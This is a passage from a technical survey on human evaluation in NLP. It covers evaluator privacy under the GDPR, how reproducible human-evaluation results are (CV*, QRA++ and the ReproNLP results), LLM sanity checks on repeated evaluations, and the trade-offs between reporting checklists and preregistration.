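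HEDS has no separate questions on any of these five details. Questions 5.2 and 5.3 cover only the texts evaluated and the responses collected, which leaves out recruitment and payment records. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether an answer to "How old are you?" on a sign-up form is a response. A group that counts only ratings as responses might answer "no" even though it keeps evaluators' bank details on a shared drive.

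Under 5.4, "no impact assessment carried out" could mean that a group considered the risk and found it low, or that it never considered the risk. A sentence giving the reason would show which. The reason is easy to give when three adults rate summaries of published news. A group that shows evaluators thousands of patient letters probably needs an assessment, because large-scale use of special category data is one of the examples in Article 35. The group would have to describe how it plans to use the letters, why it needs them, the risks to patients and the protections. The EDPB's April 2026 draft guidelines on scientific research may not help much with this. Inside Privacy's *Guidelines 1/2026* (2026) notes that the draft does not specifically cover health data.

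### Five evaluators at one university

Suppose a research group tests how offensive people find a chatbot's jokes, on a scale from 1 to 5. The group reports in its paper that the five evaluators were PhD students in its own department. It then publishes every rating with the evaluator's age, gender and nationality, but not their name. The last column below gives each evaluator's average rating for ten jokes about religion.

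| Evaluator | Age | Gender | Nationality | Jokes about religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | Woman | Irish | 2.1 |
| B | 26 | Man | Irish | 2.4 |
| C | 27 | Woman | Irish | 1.9 |
| D | 29 | Man | Irish | 2.2 |
| E | 41 | Woman | Brazilian | 4.6 |

If the department has only one Brazilian woman among its PhD students, any colleague can tell that she is evaluator E. They can then look up her rating of every joke, and may guess from the last column that she is religious. Even a wrong guess could affect how they treat her. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that data can fall under Article 9 even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. The group might therefore have to answer "yes" to 5.3, although it never asked anyone about religion.

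The other four evaluators could also be identified, because their ages all differ and their friends probably know how old they are. The EDPB lists colleagues among the people who might identify someone, and warns against assuming that nobody would want to try. Even if only evaluator E were identifiable, the group would have to treat the whole file as personal data unless it handled her data separately. It also shouldn't call the file "anonymous".

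The evaluation panel for *MindTailor*, a study of emotional-support replies, had four women and one man. The paper describes them only as a group. If it had listed each evaluator's ratings alongside their gender, anyone who knew that the man had taken part could have identified his ratings.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Remaining risk | Loss to other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Use broad categories, such as "under 30" and "30 or over" | Evaluator E is still the only person aged 30 or over | Exact ages |
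| Publish only gender with the ratings | Each man knows his own ratings, so he can work out which are the other man's | Any analysis by age or nationality |
| Publish only totals | Readers may be able to subtract one total from another | Any analysis of individuals |
| Restrict access to approved researchers | An approved researcher may know the department | Quick, open checking by any reader |
| Don't collect age, gender or nationality | Someone may recognise a person's pattern of ratings | Any analysis by background |

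Totals can fail in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose the group publishes the average rating of the religious jokes for all five evaluators (2.64) and for the four Irish ones (2.15). Anyone can then calculate the Brazilian evaluator's average:

5 × 2.64 − 4 × 2.15 = 13.2 − 8.6 = 4.6

The group should therefore check its published totals together, including any in the datasheet or an appendix.

Restricted access usually relies on a contract in which the recipient promises not to identify anyone. The EDPB treats such contracts as a supplement to technical protection, since the parties can change or ignore them. Restricting access works better if researchers run their analyses on the university's own server and can't download the file.

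For a panel this small, it is probably best not to collect nationality unless the paper's claim depends on it. The group could report the age range and the number of women and men in the paper, and keep both out of the ratings file. Readers would lose very little, because five people are too few to show whether background affects ratings. However, HEDS users give numbers for each subgroup under question 3.2.5, and colleagues could tell from an entry of "four Irish, one Brazilian" that the Brazilian student took part. They could not use it to find her scores if the ratings file had no nationality field.

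Reporting standards can encourage researchers to collect and publish more personal data. For tasks on subjective or social language, Kunilovskaya and colleagues include five demographic details in their reporting score. A research team that protected its evaluators by not collecting these details would score worse than one that published them all. A fairer score would give full credit for "not collected, to protect a small group".

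### Platform worker IDs

The codes that crowdsourcing platforms give workers may not be anonymous. *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (Lease, Hullman and colleagues, 2013) showed that a Mechanical Turk worker ID was also the identifier of that person's Amazon account, so anyone with the ID could open the account's public profile. Depending on the person's settings, the profile might show a name, a photograph, product reviews or a wish list.

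That result is 13 years old, and the same method may no longer work, since Amazon can change its profile pages at any time. But a fix would not protect workers whose profiles someone had already copied. Either way, researchers shouldn't publish the IDs. A worker who keeps one ID for years could appear in dozens of released datasets, one with their age, another with their country and a third with their views on immigration, and anyone could combine these into a detailed profile. The EDPB also counts ID numbers and reference codes as direct identifiers.

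Before releasing a dataset, researchers can easily replace each worker ID with a new random code. They can use different codes for every dataset and delete the list linking codes to IDs when they no longer need it. A code calculated from the ID by a standard public formula gives much weaker protection, because anyone with a list of worker IDs can run the same formula and compare the results.

### Releasing individual ratings

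Publishing individual ratings lets other researchers look for effects that averages hide, such as disagreement between evaluators or the influence of a single one. But nobody can withdraw a file once it is public, and evaluators tend to become easier to identify as more information about them appears elsewhere.

A group can often release most of the useful information without showing which ratings came from the same person. For each summary, it could publish the three scores in ascending order, such as "3, 4, 5", without evaluator codes. Readers could still calculate the averages, see where evaluators disagreed and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which does not depend on who gave which score. They could not calculate Cohen's kappa, check the effect of excluding one evaluator, or estimate how much the gap between two programs varies from person to person. If all three evaluators gave a summary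 the same score, readers would still know how each of them rated it.

Keeping one code per person makes all these analyses possible, but 300 ratings under one code almost certainly form a pattern unique to that evaluator. The file would then fail the first of the EDPB's three tests for anonymity, that no combination of values should be unique to one person. It might still be anonymous if nobody could link the pattern to a name. The board's example is opinion-survey answers with no demographic details, which are hard to link to anyone if the answers aren't recorded elsewhere.

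How to release the ratings depends mainly on the size of the group and what the ratings reveal. If 60 crowdworkers judged the grammar of weather forecasts, releasing their ratings with new random codes and no demographic details would carry little risk. The five students who rated jokes about religion know one another and may have talked about their answers, so sorted scores are safer. In either case, the evaluators need to know about the release before they agree to take part.

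### Outside Europe

The GDPR mainly covers organisations based in the EU and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It usually doesn't apply to a US university with US evaluators. Researchers there can still use the European definition of personal data to answer 5.2, but they can't sensibly explain how they complied with a law that didn't apply to them. Some may answer "no" for that reason, which would wrongly suggest that the experiment involved no personal data.

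In Europe, "GDPR" can refer to the EU regulation or to the UK's version, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which the UK has kept and amended since leaving the EU. Laboratories in Dublin and Sheffield that follow the same HEDS sheet for a ReproHum study are therefore subject to different laws.

The Article 9 list may also omit data that is dangerous to reveal in some places. It includes trade union membership but does not name caste or immigration status, although an evaluator could lose a job or be deported if either were exposed. Researchers outside the EU could state which law or ethics rules they followed, then describe the data and its risks in as much detail as the European example above.

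## Reproducibility

Researchers who repeat an evaluation seldom get exactly the same scores. If both evaluations have datasheets, researchers can look for a recorded difference that might explain the gap. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, illustrates the idea with a fragment of a neck ring in the British Museum. Seven weighings over about 30 years gave results from 87.2 to 92 grams. Museum records show that conservators removed dirt and corrosion in 1991, which accounts for the largest drop in weight. Staff also used different scales, which may account for some of the rest.

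Belz borrows from metrology, the science of measurement, the principle that reproducibility is the closeness of repeated measurements under stated conditions. Reproducibility therefore means little if nobody knows the conditions, which the datasheet records for a human evaluation. The repeat evaluations carried out so far test whether these records explain as much as the museum's do.

*QRA++* (Belz, 2025) is a method for measuring reproducibility. It uses 18 HEDS questions and four other properties, such as the test data, to assess how similar two experiments are. The questions cover the number and type of evaluators, their training, the rating instrument and the exact wording given to evaluators. When all the properties match, the results should match too, so a large gap suggests a problem. A gap is less surprising when some properties differ. The properties do not include evaluators' pay,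 for example, and Belz acknowledges that there is no objective basis yet for choosing these properties over others.

### Four types of result

Two experiments can agree in one respect and disagree in another, so QRA++ separates four types of result:

| Type | Result | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A single score | One summariser's mean fluency | CV* |
| II | A set of related scores | The mean fluency of all three summarisers | Pearson's *r*, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, or Kendall's *W* for more than two experiments |
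| III | Labels attached to pieces of text | "Contains an error" or "no error" for each summary | Kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha for more than two experiments |
| IV | A finding about which system is better | The first summariser beats the second | *P*, the share of pairs of systems that come out in the same order |

The correlations *r*, ρ and τ run from −1, where one set of scores reverses the other, to 1, where they follow the same pattern. Pearson's *r* uses the distances between scores, while ρ and τ use only their order. For labels, QRA++ treats each experiment as a single evaluator and measures how well the experiments agree.

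*P*, the proportion of system pairs that keep their order when an evaluation is repeated, is the easiest measure to interpret. Three systems form three pairs, so if a repeat reverses one pair, *P* is 2/3. Readers usually care most about the order of systems, because papers tend to claim that one system is better than another. But *P* is crude when there are few systems. A repeat that put three systems in random order would match the original order one time in six, and with two systems half the time.

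### Calculating CV*

CV* measures how far repeated scores for one system differ, relative to their mean:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × *s*\* / |*m*|

Here *n* is the number of scores and *m* is their mean. The standard deviation *s*\* includes a correction, because the usual formula tends to underestimate the spread when there are only two or three scores. It equals *s* / *c*₄(*n*), where *s* is the ordinary sample standard deviation and

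*c*₄(*n*) = √(2/(*n* − 1)) × Γ(*n*/2) / Γ((*n* − 1)/2)

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions. In practice, researchers need only a few values of *c*₄, such as 0.798 for two scores and 0.886 for three.

One experiment from ReproHum shows the calculation. Yao and colleagues built a program that writes questions and answers about children's stories, and five people rated the readability of its output from 1 to 5. The mean was 4.71 in the original and 3.85 in a later repeat. CV* follows in five steps:

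1. Subtract 1 from both scores so that the scale starts at zero, which gives 3.71 and 2.85.
2. Take their mean: (3.71 + 2.85) / 2 = 3.28.
3. Calculate the sample standard deviation, which for two scores is the difference divided by √2: 0.86 / 1.414 = 0.608.
4. Correct it for the small sample: 0.608 / 0.798 = 0.762.
5. Put the values into the formula: 100 × 1.125 × 0.762 / 3.28 = 26.14.

Without the first step, the mean would be 4.28 and CV* would be 20.03. The shift is necessary because the numbers on a scale are arbitrary. If the form had numbered the same five options from 0 to 4, identical answers would have given means of 3.71 and 2.85 without any shift. *Once Upon a Replication* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and Dinu, 2024), an earlier repeat of the same experiment, left out this step and reported a CV* of 4.10 for this program, which the ReproNLP organisers corrected to 5.24.

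For two scores, CV* is about 99.7 times their difference divided by their mean, which is nearly the percentage difference. It reaches its maximum of 199.4 whenever one score is zero and the other isn't, which distorts results for rare errors. In one experiment, evaluators counted repetitions in computer-written text. One system had 0 repetitions in the original and 13 in the repeat, and another had 0 and 9. Both got a CV* of 199.4, although 11 of the 15 pairs of systems kept their order.

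The ReproNLP organisers rate a CV* of up to about 10 as good for human evaluations, 10 to 30 as medium, and anything higher as poor. They based these bands on the values that earlier repeats had produced, not on how large a difference would mislead a reader. Researchers in other fields also use the measure. *RecourseBench* (2026) uses it to check published results on algorithmic recourse, which concerns how people can change an automated decision about them.

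### How the laboratories repeat an experiment

ReproHum normally assigns each experiment, which covers one quality criterion on one dataset, to two laboratories. Each laboratory gets ethical approval, completes a HEDS sheet and follows it exactly. The two laboratories may not discuss the work with each other, since one team's choices or early results could influence the other's. They send any questions to the project team rather than to the original authors, who have already supplied all the information they have.

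The HEDS sheet fixes the design before anyone sees a rating. Afterwards, the laboratory reports the original and new results side by side, lists every known difference between the experiments, and calculates the QRA++ measures. Readers can then check whether the laboratory followed its plan.

The project eventually stopped trying to settle every unclear detail of the original studies because this proved impossible. Belz and colleagues also argue that an evaluation should be robust to minor differences. Few readers would care that one program beat another if it did so only when the instructions appeared in a certain font.

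The argument is sound for details that are minor, but nobody can be sure which ones are. For example, the original instructions for the experiment on children's stories no longer existed. In *ReproHum #0031-01*, the repeat with the mean of 3.85, Braun (2025) therefore used new ones and kept them as short as possible. Short instructions leave more to each evaluator's judgment. If both laboratories use the same substitute for a lost detail and both get results that differ from the original's, the substitute could be the cause.

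### Results from 2025

The 2025 round of ReproNLP covered six experiments and eight repeats. In the table, CV* is the average over all the systems in an experiment:

| Original experiment | Task | Evaluators per experiment | Mean CV* | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Pick the most and least informative of four summaries | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Hosking and Lapata | Pick the text closer in meaning to the input | Unknown in the original, 120 in each repeat | 4.11 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
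| Yao and colleagues | Rate readability from 1 to 5 | 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Reif and colleagues | Rate meaning preservation from 0 to 100 | 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
| Gu and colleagues | Pick the better of two summaries | 4 | 33.89 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| August and colleagues | Say whether a definition contains an error | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

The repeats of the first two experiments matched the originals almost perfectly. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, a system's score is the share of times evaluators picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst. The four scores were 0.26, 0.06, −0.13 and −0.18 in the original and 0.25, 0.08, −0.13 and −0.19 in the repeat. All six pairs of systems kept the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Two separate repeats of Hosking and Lapata's experiment both matched the original order, which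 would happen by chance one time in 576.

The very low CV* values are partly due to how scores based on best and worst choices work. These scores always add up to about zero, so a strict group of evaluators can't lower them all, as it can on a scale from 1 to 5. They also run from −1 to 1, so 1 is added to every score to calculate CV*, which makes the differences look small relative to the mean. If the evaluators in the repeat of Bai and colleagues' experiment had picked at random, every system would have scored about 0, and the mean CV* would have been about 15.6. That is in the medium band and well below the 25.85 for Yao and colleagues, whose rankings were all reproduced. The matching order of the systems is therefore better evidence of reproducibility than the CV* of 1.08.

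In the readability experiment, every score fell but the order stayed the same:

| Source of the questions and answers | Original | Repeat | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.51 |
| Yao and colleagues' program | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.14 |
| An older program | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.91 |

Three systems can easily rank in the same order by chance, but Braun also tested the differences between them. As in the original experiment, Yao and colleagues' program was significantly better than the older one and significantly worse than people. Readers would choose the same program based on either experiment, but they would reach different conclusions about whether its output was nearly perfect.

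August and colleagues' experiment failed on both counts. Two evaluators, who could look things up online, checked definitions of scientific terms written by three systems. The main result was the share of definitions in which both evaluators found an error:

| System | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% |

The large differences between the systems in the original almost disappear in the repeat. With a looser rule that counts an error if either evaluator found one, the repeat gives exactly 78% for all three systems. The mean CV* then improves to 39.46, even though the repeat no longer ranks the systems.

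CV* also depends on how researchers present a result. If August and colleagues had reported the share of definitions *without* an error, the same judgments under the stricter rule would have given a mean CV* of 42.71 instead of 58.71. The repeat would still have reversed two of the three pairs.

The measures can disagree sharply, as they did in Gu and colleagues' experiment. One repeat ranked the two systems in the original order, with a mean CV* of 43.46. The other reversed the order but had a lower CV* of 23.25, because its scores were closer to the original ones. A report that gave only CV* would have made the second repeat look more successful.

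Reif and colleagues showed their scores only in a bar chart, so the team repeating the experiment had to estimate them by counting pixels. The estimates were accurate to about 0.3%, an error far too small to explain why the system that came first in the original experiment came last in the repeat.

### Patterns from 2023 to 2025

Some of the clearest evidence that recorded conditions matter comes from automatic scoring. Belz compares eight runs of a study in which programs graded essays. The mean CV* was 8.72 for the four runs that used the same test data and random seed, and 14.87 for the four that used different data and seeds. Pairs of systems also kept their order more often in the first group (71% against 56%). The data and the seed changed together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

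Belz and colleagues combined the HEDS answers and CV* values for 26 human evaluation experiments from three years of ReproNLP. They report that CV* tends to be lower when an experiment has more evaluators, offers fewer response options and uses relative judgments, such as picking the better of two outputs, instead of direct ratings.

The strongest pattern is for the number of evaluators. Of the 14 experiments with at least seven evaluators, 13 had a CV* below 23. Of the 11 with two to six evaluators, eight had a CV* above 25. The other three, all from one paper by Lin and colleagues, had very low CV*s (2.83, 7.18 and 9.89) with only three evaluators each. The remaining experiment fits neither group because the original had four evaluators and a repeat had 35. The pattern is also to be expected, since one unusually strict person affects the mean of three people much more than the mean of 100.

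The evidence that offering fewer response options improves reproducibility is weak. Seven of the nine experiments with a CV* below 11 offered three options or fewer, but so did 17 of all 26 experiments, so we would expect about six of the nine even if the number of options made no difference. August and colleagues' yes/no question had one of the worst results.

The mean CV* is 16.35 over 11 experiments with relative judgments and 23.06 over 10 experiments with direct ratings. The medians are in the opposite order, at 20.48 for relative judgments and 18.16 for direct ratings. Two very poor results raise the mean for direct ratings, which would be 14.55 without them. The difference between the two means is 6.7, with a standard error of about 7.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

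The experiments with relative judgments also had more evaluators. Separating the experiments by size changes the picture:

| Evaluators | Mean CV*, relative judgments | Mean CV*, direct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more | 13.09 (9 experiments) | 6.95 (2 experiments) |
| Two to six | 31.03 (2 experiments) | 27.09 (8 experiments) |
| All | 16.35 (11 experiments) | 23.06 (10 experiments) |

Direct ratings did better among both the larger and the smaller experiments. Relative judgments did better overall only because nine of the 11 experiments that used them were large, compared with two of the 10 that used direct ratings. The overall averages are therefore no reason to switch to relative judgments, but two of the four groups contain only two experiments, which is too few to show that direct ratings are better.

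The averages have other weaknesses. Some CV* values are calculated from two experiments and others from three, and Belz and colleagues warn that the two kinds aren't directly comparable. Several experiments come from the same paper, so they aren't independent. Relative judgments based on best and worst choices get lower CV* values for the arithmetical reasons described above, whether or not people make them more consistently.

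In the reports, results for demanding tasks also reproduced less well than results for simple ones. Results for checking scientific facts and counting repetitions reproduced poorly, while those for judging clarity reproduced well. This pattern is plausible, but HEDS has no question on how demanding a task is, so someone has to decide that separately. If they already know the results, they may be more inclined to call a task demanding if its results reproduced poorly.

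All these comparisons are limited because nobody assigned the designs at random. The original researchers chose a design to suit their task, budget and systems, and any of these could affect how well the result can be reproduced. For a proper test, researchers could take one set of summaries, randomly assign evaluators to relative judgments or direct ratings, and run each version several times with groups of three and groups of 30. They could fill in a HEDS sheet for each version to confirm that nothing else had changed.

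### When two repeats disagree

Sometimes two laboratories follow the same design and get very different results. In the 2024 round, two groups repeated an experiment in which people ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts by how well they covered the important points. Loakman and Lin's repeat confirmed the order of all three systems, while the other confirmed the order of only one of the three pairs. In an experiment on meeting summaries, the results of one repeat had a correlation of 0.99 with the original results, and those of the other had a correlation of 0.01.

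Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, point out that recorded properties can't explain a difference in results between two repeats of an evaluation if those properties are the same in both. The cause must be something else, such as who happened to take part or a mistake by one laboratory.

The organisers added a check with language models in 2025 to decide which repeat to believe. If three people judged each item in the original, they use three different models. Each model gets the human instructions with as few changes as possible, plus a description of the rating scale and the required answer format. The organisers then combine the models' answers in the same way as the human answers. If they can't extract an answer from a model's output after a second attempt, they enter a random one.

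The method comes from Huidrom and Belz (2025), *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*. They took three studies, each with one repeat that agreed with the original and one that disagreed, and had groups of three or four models redo each evaluation. The models' results mostly matched the original and the repeat that agreed with it, although the result for grammaticality in one study was less clear. On the meeting summaries, the models' scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the original scores and close to zero with those from the repeat that disagreed.

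Huidrom and Belz suspect that a coding error attached ratings to the wrong texts, because they think an unusual sample of people would rarely produce scores unrelated to everyone else's. In another study, where the dissenting scores ran in the opposite direction, someone may have reversed the signs by mistake. A datasheet would not reveal either mistake, but comparing scores gives a laboratory a specific reason to recheck its code and data.

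In 2025, the check gave a clear answer in one of three cases:

- **August and colleagues:** the models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the three systems' definitions. This is the original order, with a correlation of 0.98 with the original scores and −0.16 with the repeat.
- **Gu and colleagues:** the models agreed with the original and one repeat on which system was better. But there were only two systems, and the models' mean ranks for them were 1.33 and 1.35, so the result was close to a tie.
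- **Reif and colleagues:** the models matched the original on 10 of 15 pairs and the repeat on 9. Their scores were closer to the repeat's, but correlated better with the original's. Belz and colleagues treat this case as unresolved.

The main objection is that models may share a bias with one group of evaluators. If the original evaluators and the models both prefer long, confident answers, they will agree, and a second group that looks past the style will seem wrong. Huidrom and Belz argue that models may come closer to the judgment of the whole population because they learned from so much text. But people who write online are not a random sample of a summariser's users, and developers also train models to give answers that raters like.

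Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Huidrom and Belz report that nine groups of models agreed closely on the meeting summaries, but each group consisted of four models chosen from the same six, so any two groups shared at least two models. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these checks and would probably miss fewer factual errors, but that doesn't make their biases independent of one another or of people's.

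The two researchers acknowledge in a related paper, *Ask Me Like I'm Human* (2025), that it is hard to predict whether an LLM judge will work in a new setting. They believe disagreements between repeats of a human evaluation are a special case, because the models have to agree strongly with one result and disagree strongly with the other. This rules out models that answer at random, but not a bias the models share, which would produce the same pattern.

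Whether a scientific definition contains an error is a question of fact, so specialists could settle it better than a group of models by checking a sample of the disputed definitions against reference works. Readability has no such standard, but a third, larger group of people would still be more informative than the models. Belz and colleagues say that a repeat may have been done well even if the models' ratings differ from its results, since its evaluators could have been an unusual group.

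### Two repeats of the readability experiment

The experiment on children's stories is a good test of what datasheets can explain, because both repeats have one and the evaluators differ in recorded ways:

| | Original | Student repeat (2024) | Expert repeat (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Three experts in language processing and two in education | Five undergraduates | Five experts in language processing |
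| Reward | None | Course credit | €25 voucher |
| Criteria rated | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Yao and colleagues' program | 4.71 | 4.52 | 3.85 |
| Older program | 4.08 | 4.17 | 3.14 |
| People | 4.95 | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| Mean CV* against the original | – | 4.79 | 25.85 |

Braun considers the repeat with experts closer to the original design than the repeat with students, mainly because the experts had a similar background to the original evaluators. But the experts' scores were much further from the original scores than the students' were. If the recorded properties predicted how well scores recur, the students' scores should have differed more.

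Braun suggests that the vague definition of readability, the absence of education experts or a change in expectations could have lowered the scores. The original evaluators worked before ChatGPT appeared, and people may have become more demanding since. But the students also took part after ChatGPT appeared, and their scores hardly fell, so changed expectations alone can't explain the difference between the repeats. The experts may have followed the technology more closely than the students, or may have been stricter about one criterion because they had no others to consider.

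Chance could also account for part of the gap. If individual evaluators' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of five has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.32. Two laboratories with identical datasheets would then often differ by 0.3 points or more. With 50 evaluators in each group, the standard error would be 0.1. Making the averages more stable requires recruiting more evaluators, not just recording how many there were.

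A ranking can recur without high agreement between evaluators. Florescu and colleagues found that the students' Krippendorff's alpha for readability was between −0.13 and 0.05, depending on the system, yet the students ranked the three systems in the original order. Most of their ratings were high, which can lower alpha as it does kappa, and averaging over many items removes some of the disagreement. Belz and Thomson therefore wonder whether agreement is the right sign of a good experiment, and suggest that a trial repeat might be a better test.

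Neither team could have made this comparison from the original paper alone, which described the evaluators only as "five human participants". Information about their expertise came from correspondence with the authors, as did the spreadsheet the evaluators had filled in, which explained readability differently from the paper. Braun thinks that a repeat based only on the paper would have looked quite different and might have produced different results. A datasheet completed in 2022 would have preserved the evaluators' background and the exact wording, and perhaps a link to the lost instructions. A later team could then have listed the differences between the experiments at once, but it would still have needed new experiments to find out which differences lowered the scores.

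## The cost of reporting and how to secure it

A datasheet from 2022 would have helped both teams that repeated the readability experiment, but Yao and colleagues would have had to write it, with little benefit to themselves. Shimorina and Belz see this as the general problem with efforts like HEDS, because researchers can publish without a datasheet and it mostly helps whoever follows up the work. They expected researchers to keep avoiding the form unless an event required it or the field came to expect it.

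### The cost of a datasheet

Early users found HEDS time-consuming, but there seem to be no published completion times. By May 2022, Shimorina and Belz knew of only three sheets completed outside the ReproGen shared task. The shorter form they planned that year doesn't seem to have appeared, and version 3.0 is longer.

If a multiple-choice answer takes 30 seconds and a text box takes two minutes, the summariser group's 62 questions would take just under an hour and a half, and the 125 questions for an experiment with four criteria would take just under three hours. These timings are guesses, and a power analysis alone could take longer than answering all the other questions.

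Whether three hours is too much depends on how many people use the sheet. If each later user saves ten hours, the field needs at least three users for every ten sheets to recover the time spent filling them in. Sheets for a paper's central experiment are the most likely to reach that rate.

Some of those later users are the authors themselves. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, surveyed 149 researchers in language processing and machine learning in 2022 and another 149 in 2024. Of the 2024 respondents, 82 had tried to repeat some of their own research in the previous five years. Some had trouble because colleagues had left or because they couldn't remember how their code worked. A research group with high turnover therefore benefits from keeping good records, though a student who is about to leave may not.

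### What researchers say and what they do

In the 2024 survey, 144 of 149 respondents thought work in their field should be easy to recreate, but only 14 were happy with how the field handled reproducibility. Of the 108 who had run a human evaluation in the previous five years, 36 had tried to repeat one, and 26 of those had struggled to get full details of the design. Two thirds of all respondents (99) said they always or frequently give full details of their own human evaluations, including the interface and instructions. The paper's text misstates the 36 and the subject of this last question, but its charts are clear.

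Published papers don't match that last answer. Mei and colleagues found that about half of papers included instructions and 28% included the interface or its code. The samples differ, and people who care about reproducibility were probably more likely to take the survey. The question also went to 41 people who had run no human evaluation in the previous five years, so some of them may have described what they intend to do.

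Thomson and colleagues also looked for changes between the two surveys. Two people outside the author team sorted the answers by whether they showed that researchers were repeating experiments, making their own work easier to repeat, or valuing reproducibility. Evidence of repeating experiments and of valuing reproducibility rose significantly. Evidence of making work easier to repeat also rose, but not significantly, which fits the incentive problem, since researchers can value reproducibility without spending the time it takes to document an experiment.

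The audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues found similar evidence. The purpose of a task (building a dataset or evaluating a system) was a much better predictor than publication year of whether training, agreement or other quality control was reported. We would expect this if authors document what they want others to use.

### Shorter alternatives

ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review system for the ACL conferences, introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist in December 2021. Its announcement, *Arr Changes December* (2021), describes the checklist as "intended to inform and educate". Authors who answer "yes" to a question name the section of the paper that contains the information, and those who answer "no" explain why. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research Checklist* (2024) states that a "no" is not grounds for rejection.

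Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues' *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), the published form for a survey of language technology for social good, contains the current wording. Five questions cover human participants:

- **D1:** Did the authors report the full instructions, including screenshots and any warnings about risks?
- **D2:** Did they report how they recruited and paid participants, and discuss whether the pay was adequate given, for example, the country where participants live?
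- **D3:** Did they discuss whether and how people consented to the use of their data?
- **D4:** Did an ethics board approve the data collection or exempt it?
- **D5:** Did they report the annotators' basic demographic and geographic characteristics?

To preregister a study, researchers post their plan on a website that time-stamps it. They can keep the plan private until they finish and can change it later if they explain why. The 20 questions on human evaluation in *Preregistering NLP Research* cover most of the study design but not evaluators' pay. Its authors say preregistration adds little work in their experience, especially if an ethics board already requires a similar description. They acknowledge that a dishonest researcher could register several plans and reveal only the one that worked.

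They prefer a stronger version, the registered report. Reviewers assess the plan before the experiment, and a journal that accepts it promises to publish the results however they turn out. Guaranteed publication rewards authors for the extra writing, and reviewers can correct a bad sample or an unclear question before anyone has paid for ratings. In 2021 they knew of no language-processing journal that offered registered reports.

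*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of how developers have tested a general-purpose AI model. The card has fields for the languages and types of input tested, benchmark scores with their metrics and prompts, safety tests, and outside risk assessments, but none for human evaluators.

The shortest option is the minimum report that Mei and colleagues recommend, a paragraph in the paper itself. They accept that teams working quickly may put speed before documentation, but want those teams to say so openly.

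| Record | Main content | When researchers write it | Who checks it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDS 3.0 | Design of one experiment | Preferably before the experiment | No routine check | Considerable, but no published times |
| ACL checklist | Instructions, recruitment, pay, consent, ethics review and demographics | At submission | Reviewers and editors | Five questions on participants, plus the text they refer to |
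| Preregistration | Planned design, hypothesis and analysis | Before data collection | Readers who compare the plan with the paper | Little, according to its supporters |
| EvalCard | Benchmark and safety results for a model | At the model's release | Readers, who should have a way to challenge claims | Not yet measured |
| Minimum report | Sample, evaluators, training and agreement | While writing the paper | Reviewers | About 150 words |

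### Two short records of the summariser experiment

Following the example by Mei and colleagues, the summariser group might write:

> We evaluated three summarisation programs on 100 articles from a news test set. Three evaluators, all university graduates recruited online, rated the fluency of all 300 summaries on a 5-point scale after a short training session. Agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.31). We report mean scores with bootstrapped 95% confidence intervals. The appendix contains the instructions and a screenshot of the form.

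This is a big improvement on "three annotators rated fluency". Readers can see how many ratings each summary had and that the evaluators often disagreed. But they can't tell from "100 articles from a news test set" that the group took the first 100. The paragraph also leaves out pay, ethics review and any rule for excluding ratings. Readers would have to look in the appendix to learn that the evaluators had no definition of fluency.

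On the ACL checklist, the same group might give these answers:

| Question | Answer | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| D1 Instructions | Yes, Appendix A | Whether the instructions defined fluency |
| D2 Recruitment and pay | Yes, Section 4 | The hourly rate, if Section 4 gives only $0.12 per summary |
| D3 Consent | Yes, Appendix A | What the evaluators agreed to |
| D4 Ethics review | No, because the task carried no risk | Whether the group ever contacted a board |
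| D5 Demographics | No, because we did not collect them | The evaluators' language background |

Readers can look up the details behind the first three answers in the paper. But the five questions don't cover the number of evaluators, the choice of articles, the rating scale, agreement between evaluators or excluded ratings. Other parts of the checklist cover the number of examples in a dataset and the use of error bars, but not how the group ran the evaluation. A group could honestly answer "yes" to all five questions and still leave out most of what another laboratory would need to repeat the experiment.

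Using both records would take little more effort than using one and would cover pay and ethics as well as the basic design. Readers would still not know how the group chose its articles.

### Testing the ACL checklist

Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved when the checklist arrived. They fitted an interrupted time series to the reporting scores from their audit. This method estimates the trend before an event and compares it with what happened afterwards:

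score = *a* + *b* × time + *c* × post + *d* × time × post

"Post" is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 on. If time counts years from 2022, *b* is the yearly rise before the checklist, *c* is the jump in 2022, and *d* is the change in the yearly rise.

Suppose scores had been rising by 3 points a year and were heading for 52 in 2022. Instead, they reached 53 that year and then rose by only 1 point a year. This gives *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *d* = −2. By 2025 the score would be 56, which is higher than ever but 5 points below the 61 they would have reached on the old trend.

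The real scores had the same general shape. They rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, went up slightly more than expected in 2022, and then grew more slowly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a large immediate improvement.

These results can't establish whether the checklist helped, did nothing or slowed progress:

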